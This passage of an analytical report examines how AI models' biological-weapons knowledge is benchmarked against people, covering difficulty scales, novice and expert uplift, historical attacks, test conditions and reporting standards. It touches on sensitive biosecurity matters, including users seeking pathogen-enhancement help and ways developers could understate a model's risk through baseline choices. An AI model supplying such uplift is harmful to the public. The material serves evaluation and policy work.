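Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues can't check the world estimates directly. Instead, they gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants or those from a single country, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test.

The models did well on the ICAR puzzles, with average errors of 3 to 4 percentage points. Assuming that everyone performed like the subgroup gave an average error of 6.8 points, so the models' adjustments helped. Their errors were larger on PISA, at 9 to 11 points, and on TIMSS, at 12 to 16 points. Making no adjustment on TIMSS gave an error of about 13 points. The models' TIMSS estimates also correlated less strongly with the true rates (0.53 to 0.71) than the unadjusted figures did (0.83 on average). These correlations may not be strictly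 comparable, but there is little sign that the models' adjustments helped on TIMSS.

The results also varied by country. The correlation between estimated and actual success was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, but about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, where the models' estimates gave almost no indication of which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the models have a Western bias, and they see the results as a sign that the method fails predictably, as cultural distance from the models' training data grows. That may be true, but most of the world's population lives outside the West, and a method meant to avoid relying on WEIRD samples works best in WEIRD countries.

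Estimating success across the whole world is harder than any of these checks. In the checks, the subgroup was part of the larger group, and everyone had taken the test. The world also includes adults who left school at ten and people who never went. DeepSeek-V3.1's estimates of worldwide success on the ICAR puzzles differed from the test-takers' actual results by an average of 17 points, and Grok 3's by 34. Some difference is reasonable because the test-takers were mostly students, but nobody knows which model was closer to the true worldwide success rates.

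Other research gives reason to doubt that language models can judge what people find difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models couldn't suppress their own knowledge well enough to imitate a struggling student. Larger models didn't reliably do better and tended to agree with each other more than with real students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam.

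Romero and colleagues' method should be less prone to this, because the model starts from a real success rate. But for hazardous knowledge, the only real rate may come from a few dozen experts. If the model underestimated the difficulty, rare knowledge would look common, and evaluators might conclude that a chatbot with that knowledge adds little danger.

### Where the scale runs out

The calibration data come from school and reasoning tests, which are very different from weapons work. Among the pupils who took PISA, the question about walking speed has a level of only 0.7. Even if all 189 people in the ReliabilityBench sample had answered every question, the lowest success rate above zero would be one in 189, or level 2.3. The other samples are much larger, but their questions are for schoolchildren or need no specialised knowledge.

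The ADeLe questions do include harder science. *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists 447 biology questions from a general academic benchmark and several sets of chemistry tasks, such as working out how to synthesise a target molecule, but no set on laboratory work in virology. The top level, 5+, covers everything from graduate education upwards, so it would include both a routine question from a master's course in microbiology and one that only a veteran of a weapons programme could answer. GPT-4o gave no usable rating for 0.9% of the original questions, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged them. Questions about weapons seem especially likely to trigger those filters.

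Estimates are least certain at this end of the scale. Suppose a model overestimates the success rate by 3 percentage points, which is about the lowest average error on the ICAR puzzles. If the true rate is 47%, the estimate is 50% and the level hardly changes, but if the true rate is 0.1%, the estimate is 3.1%, which makes a level 3 question appear to be level 1.5.

Testing the public directly would avoid relying on the language model but would require very large samples. To be 95% sure of finding at least one person with a skill that one in 100,000 people have, researchers would have to test about 300,000 people. For a skill that only 1,000 people in the world have, they would have to test about 24 million.

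Lucky guesses also distort the levels. A VCT question with six statements has 64 possible combinations of answers, so someone who ticks boxes at random has a one in 64 chance of getting it right. If everyone on earth guessed, the question would be at level 1.8, even if nobody knew the answer. A question with ten statements would be at level 3. ADeLe rates how easy a question is to guess separately from the other demands, but the formula does not correct for guessing.

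### A bar that almost any model clears

A simple public baseline, without the formula, has a more basic problem, which is that untrained people can score not far above chance. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge, reports that untrained crowdworkers scored 34.5% on its four-option questions, where guessing alone gives 25%. It estimates expert accuracy at 89.8%, based on 95th-percentile scores from the exams behind the test where these were available and educated guesses where they were not.

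The public would do far worse on specialist questions whose answers are hard to guess. Novices in the 2025 screen study scored only about 5% on the VCT, even with the internet and plenty of time. Most people without those resources would probably score close to zero.

A model that scored 10% would beat this baseline, and so would Grok 4.6, which scored 67.4%. The baseline can't separate a model that knows a little virology from one that outscores nearly all virologists. If a safety framework required stronger safeguards for every model that beat the public on such a test, the rule would cover almost any capable model. A cautious regulator might accept that for a while, but the rule wouldn't show when models became more dangerous, because they would have beaten the public long before.

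Using the world's population as the baseline lowers the bar further. Romero and colleagues note that their population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so AI may match it more easily than it would match a group of healthy, educated people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends limiting the baseline to adults with an upper secondary education for tests of general intelligence, but this would hardly raise the bar in virology.

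Romero and colleagues have a good reply, which is to use the population to set the scale's units, just as the distance from the North Pole to the equator was once used to define the metre. Evaluators don't have to treat the average person as the pass mark. They can compare students, virologists and models on the same scale, and a developer could set its threshold at level 6 if the danger began there.

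The general public can serve as the yardstick for hazardous knowledge only if the scale extends to expert level. If the scale ends at 5, it can't distinguish a model at 6 from one at 7. Researchers would also have to recruit and test virologists to place them on the scale, and the result would again depend on which ones agreed to take part.

### What a public standard can still do

The population scale is useful for describing how rare a piece of knowledge is, which AI Frontiers' argument depends on. For very rare knowledge, counting specialists is likely to work better than testing the public or asking a language model. For example, if 20,000 people in the world specialise in a certain laboratory method and 22% of them can answer a question about it, that makes 4,400 people and puts the question at level 6.3 with a base of 10. If there are actually 200,000 specialists, the level drops only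 to 5.3, so even a rough count narrows the range. The calculation leaves out people in neighbouring fields who also know the answer, and they could outnumber the specialists.

However, rare knowledge isn't necessarily dangerous. In ADeLe, the major schools of Sanskrit poetics are at level 5+, while almost everyone knows how to start a fire. A question's level roughly indicates how many people could already answer it, but a biologist still has to judge what they could do with the answer.

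Laypeople can also help test-makers discard questions that don't measure specialist knowledge. If 300 out of 1,000 adults answer an open-ended question correctly, a model that gets it right hasn't shown that it knows anything unusual. If none of them can, the true share is probably below 0.3%, which puts the question at level 2.5 or higher. A sample of this size can't distinguish level 3 from level 7. SecureBio's web-search check on the VCT questions was a stricter version of this filter. Participants don't have to represent the world's population, as long as they haven't trained in the field and make a serious attempt at the questions.

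## Should thresholds follow what novices gain or what experts gain?

A model might help millions of beginners a little or a few thousand specialists a lot, and people who study biological risk disagree about which is worse. Developers couldn't settle the question even if they knew exactly how many people already had a given piece of dangerous knowledge.

### The case for novices

Killing on a large scale takes both a motive and the ability to act on it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues that the two rarely occur together. Someone able to release a plague is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill and discipline. If lack of skill stops most such people, a chatbot that could talk them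 through the whole procedure would remove the main obstacle. Amodei compares this to technical support for someone who doesn't understand computers, but lasting weeks or months.

The size of each group also matters, as in AI Frontiers' argument about virologists. Novices greatly outnumber specialists, so a tiny rise in each novice's chance of success could outweigh a large rise in each specialist's. Amodei wouldn't expect an attack as soon as one became widely possible, but he sees a serious risk that someone among millions of people would carry out a major one within a few years.

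According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thinks models without safeguards are probably now approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but not a biology degree, produce a biological weapon from start to finish. A tripling could raise such a person's chance of success from 10% to 30% or from 0.01% to 0.03%, so the ratio alone doesn't show how dangerous that person has become.

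People worried about amateurs before chatbots existed. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) quotes a 2008 article that imagined people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages. It lists the fear of do-it-yourself biologists arming terrorists among the "myths" it challenges. This history is only weak evidence about language models, because they can answer a novice's questions and cheaper kits and equipment can't. But it suggests forecasters can overlook the obstacles that remain after a new tool arrives.

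Amodei himself thinks the best objection is that bad actors may not use the help even if it works. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and takes months of patience that most disturbed individuals don't have. He replies that this is weak protection, because ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers do plan patiently, and even a rare motive has to arise only once for an attack to happen.

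### The case for experts

Experts can probably make use of a flawed model sooner than novices can. They know what to ask, they notice when an answer makes no sense, and many of them can test a doubtful suggestion in a laboratory. A novice may have to wait until the model is reliable enough to follow without checking. If so, experts' gains are an early warning, and a developer who waits for novices to succeed in a trial will learn of the danger only after better-trained people have had the same help for some time. If this argument is right, Hong and colleagues' trial offers little reassurance, even though beginners with models were no more likely to finish the core laboratory tasks than beginners without them.

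Experts won't necessarily benefit before novices do, because novices have more to learn, as their large gains on the VCT suggest. A virologist may gain less from the same advice if she already knows most of it. Experts will probably benefit first where the model often makes mistakes that only they can catch. Novices could benefit more where the model is right about something every expert knows.

A threshold based on what experts gain is also awkward because a model built for biology is meant to help experts. The threshold would have to distinguish help with a weapon from help with a vaccine, even though much of the laboratory work is the same.

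Another argument for watching experts is that past attackers had scientific training. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. According to Transformer, the letters killed five people and remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. But this is almost the only such case. Researchers in a Swiss project described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018) pointed out that the letters were the only large-scale misuse of life science research up to that time, although many of the tools had been available for years.

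#### What Aum Shinrikyo's scientists failed to do

The other standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway. It also ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any known non-state group. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the head of that programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to PhD studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor, and the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons.

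As far as anyone knows, the biological programme harmed no one. In 1990 cult members drove trucks past two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Imperial Palace, spraying a liquid they believed contained botulinum toxin. The liquid had not harmed the mice they tested it on, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but did not get sick. In 1993 they spread anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, but the bacteria came from a vaccine strain. Several members accidentally inhaled the material and reported no ill effects.

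Most of these details come from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary who led the project, attributed part of the failure to the fact that the chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, was a virologist and not a bacteriologist (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", he said, whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's two sarin attacks, in 1994 and 1995, killed at least 20 people.

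The Aum case is therefore evidence that trained people have tried to commit mass murder with biology, but not that their training made them good at it. Endo would count as an expert in many studies, yet he lacked the practical skill needed to work with bacteria. A model might have helped someone like him a great deal, since he knew enough biology to use advice from a neighbouring field.

It is harder to say that a model would have made the programme succeed. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful strain, and that even with one, several other obstacles would probably have stopped it. According to CNAS, its leaders also exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's founder. Better technical advice might not have helped people who attacked with a weapon after the mice they tested it on had survived.

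### A simple model of the added risk

The two sides are partly arguing about different factors in the same product. The risk that a model adds through a group of people is

added risk = *N* × *m* × Δ*p* × *H*

where *N* is the size of the group, *m* is the share who intend an attack, Δ*p* is the rise in their chance of success when they have the model, and *H* is the harm a successful attack does. The argument for novices rests mostly on *N*, and the argument for experts on Δ*p* and *H*.

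All the numbers in the table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that one person in a million in each group intends an attack and that every successful attack does the same harm.

| | Science graduates | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 50 million | 10,000 |
| People who intend an attack | 50 | 0.01 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.01% | 5% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.1% | 10% |
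| Expected extra successful attacks | 0.045 | 0.0005 |

The specialists gain 5 percentage points and the graduates gain less than a tenth of a point, but the graduates add 90 times as much risk because there are 5,000 times as many of them. If the model did not help graduates, their chance would stay at 0.01% and all the added risk would come from the specialists.

The two groups contribute equally if the graduates' chance rises from 0.01% to 0.011%, and the ranking flips if it rises by less. No trial could detect so small a difference. Researchers would need roughly 10,000 graduates with the model and 10,000 without it to detect even the tenfold rise in the table with reasonable reliability. A trial with a hundred or so participants can find no effect when the true effect is large enough to make graduates the main danger.

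#### Intent, patience and harm

Amodei's argument implies that specialists are less likely than other people to want an attack, which would widen the graduates' lead. To match the graduates, the specialists would need a rate of intent 90 times higher, or about one in 11,000, which is roughly one person in a group of 10,000.

History gives only a very rough idea of the real rate. US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, which would come to about 250,000 over 25 years. If one attacker came from a group of that size, the rate would be one in 250,000, but with a single case the 95% interval runs from about one in 10 million to one in 45,000. Even at the top of that range, the specialists in the example would contribute only a quarter as much as the graduates. The calculation also leaves out people who wanted to attack but never tried.

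The ranking could reverse again if few graduates have the patience to carry out an attack. Suppose that only one in a hundred of the graduates who intend an attack would keep at it for the months it takes, while all the specialists would. The graduates' contribution then falls to 0.00045, slightly below the specialists' 0.0005. Lack of patience, Amodei's best objection to his own argument, could therefore cancel the graduates' advantage in numbers if it holds for nearly all of them.

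Equal harm is the least plausible of the assumptions. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) uses an estimate from earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism that an attack with ten times as many deaths is only about three times less likely. At that rate, an attack 90 times as deadly would be about nine or ten times less likely, and very large attacks would account for most of the expected deaths. If only specialists could carry out attacks of that size, specialists might matter more than the table suggests. However, the estimate is based on few real attacks, and the paper describes its own extrapolation from it as naive.

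If the table's numbers were right, graduates would also have carried out ten times as many successful attacks as specialists before models could help them. But the anthrax letters probably came from a specialist, and a trained virologist ran Aum's programme. These two cases are weak evidence that the invented 0.01% is too high for a typical graduate.

#### Why the number of steps matters

A single chance of success leaves out the steps that an attack requires. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) treats an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. In this model, weak actors far outnumber powerful ones, but if an attack happens, a powerful actor is the likely culprit. If an attack requires fewer steps, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

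Suppose graduates outnumber specialists 5,000 to 1, and a graduate has a 30% chance of completing each step while a specialist has a 90% chance. The specialist is 3⁸, or 6,561, times as likely to complete a chain of eight steps, which outweighs the graduates' greater numbers. If a model reliably took care of one step, the specialist would be only 2,187 times as likely to complete the other seven, and graduates would become the greater threat. The model could therefore change which group a threshold should follow.

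How much risk a chatbot adds depends on which step it makes easier. *Who Should We Fear More* also finds that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits people. Help with an easy step adds little risk if the user will fail at a later step anyway.

Montague (2023) reads Sandberg and Nelson as arguing that the many weak actors together pose most of the danger, although they write in their abstract that powerful actors are the likely culprits unless an attack takes few steps. Montague thinks that developing a biological agent capable of very great harm takes a large research programme, which intelligence agencies could detect. If that is right, a threshold for the worst outcomes should describe an organisation rather than a lone graduate or specialist.

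### The Nth Country Experiment

Nuclear weapons scientists faced a similar choice of whom to test in the 1960s. US officials expected more countries to seek the bomb and called the unknown next one the "Nth country". In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how hard it would be for such a country to design a weapon from public information.

The Nth Country Experiment used young physicists with new PhDs and no weapons experience. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reproduces the rules, which describe the test population as "a few well trained people" making a modest effort without classified information. David Dobson had written his thesis on atomic physics and David Pipkorn on iron under high pressure. Robert Selden, who had studied liquid helium, joined them in 1965. They could ask for computing and technical support, but only in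 writing, so that a colleague's facial expression wouldn't give anything away.

The project took about three person-years, and in April 1967 the laboratory ran a hypothetical test of the final design. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US documents, Frank told the physicists afterwards that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima explosion.

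The participants suited the question because a small state could probably find a few good physicists but nobody who had designed a bomb. Experienced weapons designers would have brought secret knowledge with them, and members of the public would have lacked the physics to use the literature. The laboratory judged the result by a fixed criterion, whether the weapon would work, and three people were enough to show that such a design was possible.

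Three physicists were not enough to show how many others could do the same. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quartile of US physics PhDs. But the test made the work harder than it would be in a real programme in one respect, because the physicists couldn't discuss their ideas with a larger technical staff. Frank calls such feedback vital.

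The experiment also left out manufacturing and procurement, because the physicists were instructed to assume that any material could be produced in any shape. Yet Frank names producing the nuclear material as one of the two major technical problems for a country that wants a small stockpile. The laboratory's cost estimates included about $60 million for production facilities and several hundred staff to run them. The National Security Archive still considers access to such material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

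### The people in between

The physicists at Livermore fell between novices and specialists because they had relevant degrees but no training in the dangerous part of their field. Arguments about AI and biology often overlook such people and contrast the disturbed loner with the PhD virologist. Endo was close to this group too, since his doctoral studies were in a different branch of microbiology from the one he needed.

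Company thresholds mention people with basic technical backgrounds, but that phrase covers both an engineer who has never held a pipette and a biology graduate who has spent two years in a laboratory. An average over all of them can be misleading. Suppose that one million of the 50 million graduates in the invented example have worked in a biology laboratory. Their chance of success rises from 0.5% to 5% with the model, and the other 49 million have no chance with or without it. The averages are still 0.01% and 0.1%, and the added risk is still 0.045, but now all of it comes from 2% of the graduates. A trial that recruited only people without laboratory experience would find no effect, and a trial of specialists would also leave out the million people who account for the risk.

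A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, gives some reason to take this group seriously. Its author, a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that AI tools already let "moderately skilled people" alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, although the tools can't invent a virus from scratch. The most important of these tools are specialised design programs, not chatbots. For one kind of protein design, the share of designs that work rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025, so a small team can now make progress that once took far more trial and error.

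Someone still has to do the laboratory work, and the article estimates that tens of thousands of workers have the necessary skills. Its author recalls producing live poliovirus in a laboratory as a 19-year-old intern. That part of the work evidently doesn't require a doctorate, though supervision and a working laboratory presumably helped. The article also mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users who hid their countries asked Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These requests sound more like they came from people with some training than from complete beginners, but that is a guess, and some of the users may have had legitimate reasons.

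### Would separate thresholds settle the dispute?

If every group matters, a developer could set a threshold for each. OpenAI and Anthropic partly do this by linking less skilled users to known weapons and more skilled users to new ones. Endo, a trained scientist who worked with well-known agents, doesn't fit neatly into either category. A third threshold for people with partial training would cover him, and would make it harder for a developer to overlook a model that helps laboratory technicians but not novices.

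But a developer would still have to decide how much gain is too much for each group. Suppose it will accept 0.001 extra attacks from either group in the table. The specialists' chance of success could then rise by 10 percentage points before the model crossed its threshold, but the graduates' chance could rise by only 0.002 percentage points. If both thresholds instead used the same word, such as "meaningful" or "significant" help, and evaluators took it to mean the same rise in both groups, the graduates' threshold would allow 5,000 times as much risk as the specialists'.

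Nobody can test the stricter threshold directly, because detecting a rise of 0.002 percentage points from 0.01% would take more than four million graduates in each group. A little over 400 specialists in each group would be enough to detect their rise from 5% to 10%. That would still be nearly a tenth of all the specialists in the example, and few of them are likely to have weeks to spare for a trial.

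In practice, a developer has to infer the graduates' gain from tests it can run, such as tests of how much the model helps specialists or how many steps beginners complete. The inference is safest when the model can't help specialists even with the hardest steps, because it is then unlikely to get a beginner past them. When specialists do gain, the developer has to judge how much of that gain depends on skills graduates lack.

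## Under what conditions should the comparison group be tested?

The comparison group's score depends on the conditions of the test. The same virologist will score higher with an afternoon and a search engine than in ten minutes without one. McCaslin and colleagues point out that if she has too little time or no reason to try, her score will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. The model will look safer than it is if she has help that no attacker could get.

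*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes testing people and models under the same conditions, which is sensible for comparing their abilities. For dangerous knowledge, McCaslin and colleagues suggest imitating the conditions of potential attackers where possible. These two rules can conflict because a model may answer a question in seconds while an attacker could spend weeks on it. No single time limit for a virologist in the comparison group matches both.

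### Time, pay and practice

More time usually raises people's scores, but only if they use it. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to give both the time people had and the time they typically spent. In their made-up example, specialists have eight hours for the whole test and spend an average of 7.5 minutes on each question. The limit is based on a pilot with three other experts. People who finish well before the limit may have nothing to add, or they may have stopped trying.

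Good pay should raise scores by keeping people interested. The made-up specialists earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of $50 to $200 if they score above 60%. Someone who worked all eight hours would earn $1,600 before any bonus, so the top bonus would add only an eighth. Most of the pay therefore rewards staying rather than answering correctly. Fourteen of the fifteen specialists rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher, but this is weak evidence because few people tell an employer that they didn't try hard. A real attacker would presumably be more motivated than someone paid to answer questions.

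Preparation and practice also raise scores. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models with human experts at planning and interpreting experiments in AI research. They paid each of their 24 experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review before starting. The experts then had up to 120 hours for the task, and none reached that limit, so lack of time probably didn't hold them back.

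The format of the test may have been more of a handicap. Experts and models described their experiments in writing, an AI coding assistant carried them out, and an automatic monitor rejected descriptions that broke the rules. In the best human attempts, the monitor rejected between five and six of about 49 proposals per run. For the model Claude Opus 5.5, which made about 24 proposals per run, it rejected about one proposal every two runs. Three quarters of the human proposals it rejected were turned down for vagueness, and the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing time, so the experts were evidently still learning how to write descriptions that would pass. Rejected proposals didn't use up the computing budget, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard the rejections as clear evidence that the set-up held people back.

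A virology test can have the same problem. People who have never encountered the VCT's all-or-nothing marking might lose credit by judging the last statement in a list carelessly. A few practice questions would reduce such losses without teaching them any virology.

Letting people confer usually raises scores as well, as the consensus score on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test suggests. Conferring is realistic if the assumed user works in a state programme with many colleagues, but not if the user is a graduate working alone.

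### What should people be allowed to look up?

Tools probably matter more than any other condition, because they set the baseline against which the model's contribution is measured. Most CBRN evaluations compare the model with a web search. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) consider this an appropriate starting point, especially for the many potential attackers with little technical training. They suggest adding specialist textbooks and technical documents that aren't on the open internet for skilled attackers who want a new or enhanced pathogen. They would also compare a new model with existing ones, but never only with those.

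A school exam uses a simpler baseline, in which students get no help. The table shows how much the choice among the four baselines can matter. Its scores are invented, and students with the new model score 40 in every case.

| What students without the new model may use | Their score | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 32 |
| Web search | 20 | 20 |
| Web search, textbooks and technical documents | 26 | 14 |
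| Web search and existing AI models | 36 | 4 |

A no-help baseline exaggerates the danger because it counts information people could have found with a search engine as part of the model's advantage. Such a baseline can make sense in ordinary research. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers switched off the models' web search so that the models couldn't find the published results. But an attacker doesn't care whether a model worked out an answer or looked it up.

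Textbooks and technical documents raise scores most for people who know which ones to open. A beginner with a university library may not know where to start, so the third baseline may be hardly higher than the second. When everyone has the right document, access to a model may improve scores little, as in the 13-hour virology task of the 2025 screen study.

When the baseline includes existing AI models, the score also depends on how well people use them. Someone who has rarely used a chatbot may get little help from an older model, which lowers the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends recording participants' previous use of AI, competence in the field and motivation before assigning them to groups. According to the paper, skill with AI and expertise in the field are likely to have the strongest influence on how much people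 benefit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, likewise recommends in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) that reports describe participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the AI system.

#### A baseline that ages

Evaluators can keep the comparison stable by limiting the comparison group to the tools available at a fixed past date. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Raman and colleagues note that Anthropic's October 2024 policy referred to the web of about 2023. A fixed baseline lets evaluators measure the combined effect of several generations of models.

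The older the baseline date, the harder its conditions are to recreate. Search engines now put AI-written answers above the results, and many web pages are newer than the baseline or were written with a chatbot's help. Participants also keep whatever they have learned from chatbots since then. Even a perfect copy of the 2021 web would not reflect the options attackers have now, because if the newest model refused to help them, they would try an older one.

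#### Five releases of four points

Updating the baseline to include the latest models solves that problem but creates another. Suppose students with web search score 20, and each of five model releases adds four points. The fifth release is the new model in the previous table.

| Release | Students' score with it | Gain over the previous baseline | Gain over web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 4 | 4 |
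| Second | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 32 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 36 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 40 | 4 | 20 |

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any gain of ten points or more. The third release needs them if the baseline is a web search, but none of the five releases does if each is compared with the one before it, even though the students' score has doubled. Raman and colleagues call reliance on comparisons with the previous release a "slippery slope", and McCaslin and colleagues call the effect "ratcheting".

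Raman and colleagues propose several thresholds. Under one of them, they would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it takes people halfway from the non-expert score to the expert score and the gain is at least ten points. Whether a model crosses this threshold depends heavily on the baseline. If experts score 50 and the non-expert score stays at 20, the halfway point is 35, and the fourth release passes it. But if evaluators reset the non-expert score after every release, each gain is only four points, so the students could reach the experts' score without any release crossing the threshold.

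A gain of four points is also much harder to detect than a gain of twenty. If students' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, researchers need about 140 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gain, but only six or seven to detect a twenty-point gain. A trial of ordinary size would therefore probably find no significant difference at any of the five steps.

The argument for a moving baseline is that safeguards on a new model can prevent only the harm the new model adds. If anyone can already score 36 with an older model, restricting the fifth release inconveniences legitimate users to lower attackers' scores by four points. This argument is strongest when nobody can withdraw the older model. Raman and colleagues point out that a company can quickly shut off a model it runs on its own computers, but can't recall one whose weights people have downloaded.

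Yet they also reject the argument for open-weight releases, because each irreversible release would become a justification for the next. The same objection could be made to Reflection's "Limited" rating for the biological risk of its model Beam, which depends on a comparison with similar open models. Evaluators could avoid choosing by running three groups: one with a web search, one that also has older models and one that also has the new model. In the example, they would report a gain of 4 points over the older models and 20 over the web search, showing readers both the latest increase and the total.

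### The average expert or the best one?

Evaluators have to turn the experts' results into one number. In *TasteVal*, at least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the baseline was the best human attempt on each. The models' scores were averages over six attempts per task. This standard is demanding for the models because it compares their average performance with the experts' best.

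Even so, Opus 5.5 did better than the best experts. On the main measure, the computing time a participant needed to reach a given result, it was 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average expert would presumably have lost by more. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results, although the coding assistant that ran the experiments was an AI model. They wanted to isolate one skill, so they gave everyone the same help with the rest of the work.

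Using the best score is a problem because it depends on how many people take the test. Suppose experts' scores on a virology test follow a bell curve with an average of 22% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The best of two experts would score about 29% on average, the best of ten about 40%, and the best of 36 about 47%. A developer could therefore make a model look safer by recruiting more people and reporting the top score. A percentile such as the 80th, which OpenAI uses for its troubleshooting test, doesn't keep rising as the group grows. In this example it would be around 32% in a large group, though an estimate from ten people would be very rough.

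#### Matching people to questions

Sehwag and colleagues compared the models with the experts' average. They recruited people who hadn't written the questions, three quarters of whom had doctorates, and matched them to questions in 33 sub-fields. The experts predicted about 20% of the results correctly, and the models between 14% and 26%.

Matching questions to each expert's specialty raises the human score. In the made-up report by McCaslin and colleagues, microbiologists score 71.2% on modifying pathogens but 58.3% on delivery mechanisms. The VCT gave each virologist only questions about methods they knew.

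How much it helps to match experts to questions depends on how close the match is. The percentages Sehwag and colleagues give for their experts' degrees and disciplines fit a group of 39 people, or little more than one per sub-field. They list zoology among the specialties of the people who answered optics questions, and software engineering among those of the people who answered microbiology questions. Some of these people may have had a second specialty that suited the questions better. But if the matches were as loose as they look, closer ones might have raised the human score, and a model that scored 26% might no longer have been ahead.

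An average over all the questions also doesn't show how well people can tell which questions they can answer. In *SciPredict*, experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought nobody could predict the result without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was highly predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% however predictable they rated the result. An expert with the same average as a model would therefore be a much better adviser, because she could tell a client which of her answers to trust. She gets no credit for this on a test that makes everyone answer every question.

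### How many experts are enough?

The same invented experts average 22% with a standard deviation of 12 points. A small group's average can differ by chance from the average of all such experts. The standard error of the group's average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people in the group.

With ten experts, the standard error is 12/√10, or 3.8 points. The 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way, from 13.4% to 30.6%. The 2.26 multiplier allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread of scores from only ten people. With 36 experts, the standard error is 12/√36, or 2 points, and the multiplier is 2.03, so the interval runs from 17.9% to 26.1%.

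Suppose a model scores 30%. A headline writer could report that it beat the experts by 8 points whether the group had ten experts or 36. With ten, 30% lies inside the interval, so the model may be no better than the average expert, but with 36 it lies well outside, so the claim is much better supported.

The model's score is uncertain too. If a model scored 28% on 322 questions, and we treat those questions as a sample from a larger stock, the score has a standard error of 2.5 points. The score lies outside the interval for the 36 experts, but the model's 6-point lead over them has a combined standard error of √(2² + 2.5²), or 3.2 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from just below zero to about 12 points, so the lead isn't quite established.

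All of this concerns the average expert. If scores follow a bell curve, a quarter of experts would still beat a model that scored 30%, no matter how many people took the test. Calling a model "above expert level" without specifying which expert is therefore misleading.

A small sample also makes it harder for a developer to show that its model is below expert level. A score of 16% lies below the interval for 36 experts but inside the interval for ten. Raman and colleagues recommend enlarging the sample when the confidence interval for a model's effect overlaps a threshold. This would remove the incentive to test few experts, which arises if a developer needs safeguards only when someone has proved that its model outperforms experts. Testing few experts widens the interval and makes that proof harder.

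### What STREAM asks developers to report

Readers can make these checks only if developers publish the details. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues for chemistry and biology benchmarks, has two levels of compliance for each item. It covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test itself. The table summarises its requirements for human baselines.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
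|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the mean | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and differences between the human test and the model's |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, how long they typically spent, and any problems |
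| No human baseline | A reason, and another way to interpret the score | Details supporting the reason, a defence of the alternative and its main uncertainties |

The model report itself has to include these details, even if another organisation tested the people or has already published the results. Otherwise a reader might have to search several documents to find out who the "experts" were.

McCaslin and colleagues expect most good reasons for omitting a human baseline to be of two kinds. First, testing people may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety. In one of their examples, export controls would restrict who could take the test and require an approval process lasting 6 to 12 months. Second, the human score may no longer be informative because even weaker models are far ahead of experts. This second reason could become common, since Ho and Berg found that models had already outgrown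 many public biology benchmarks.

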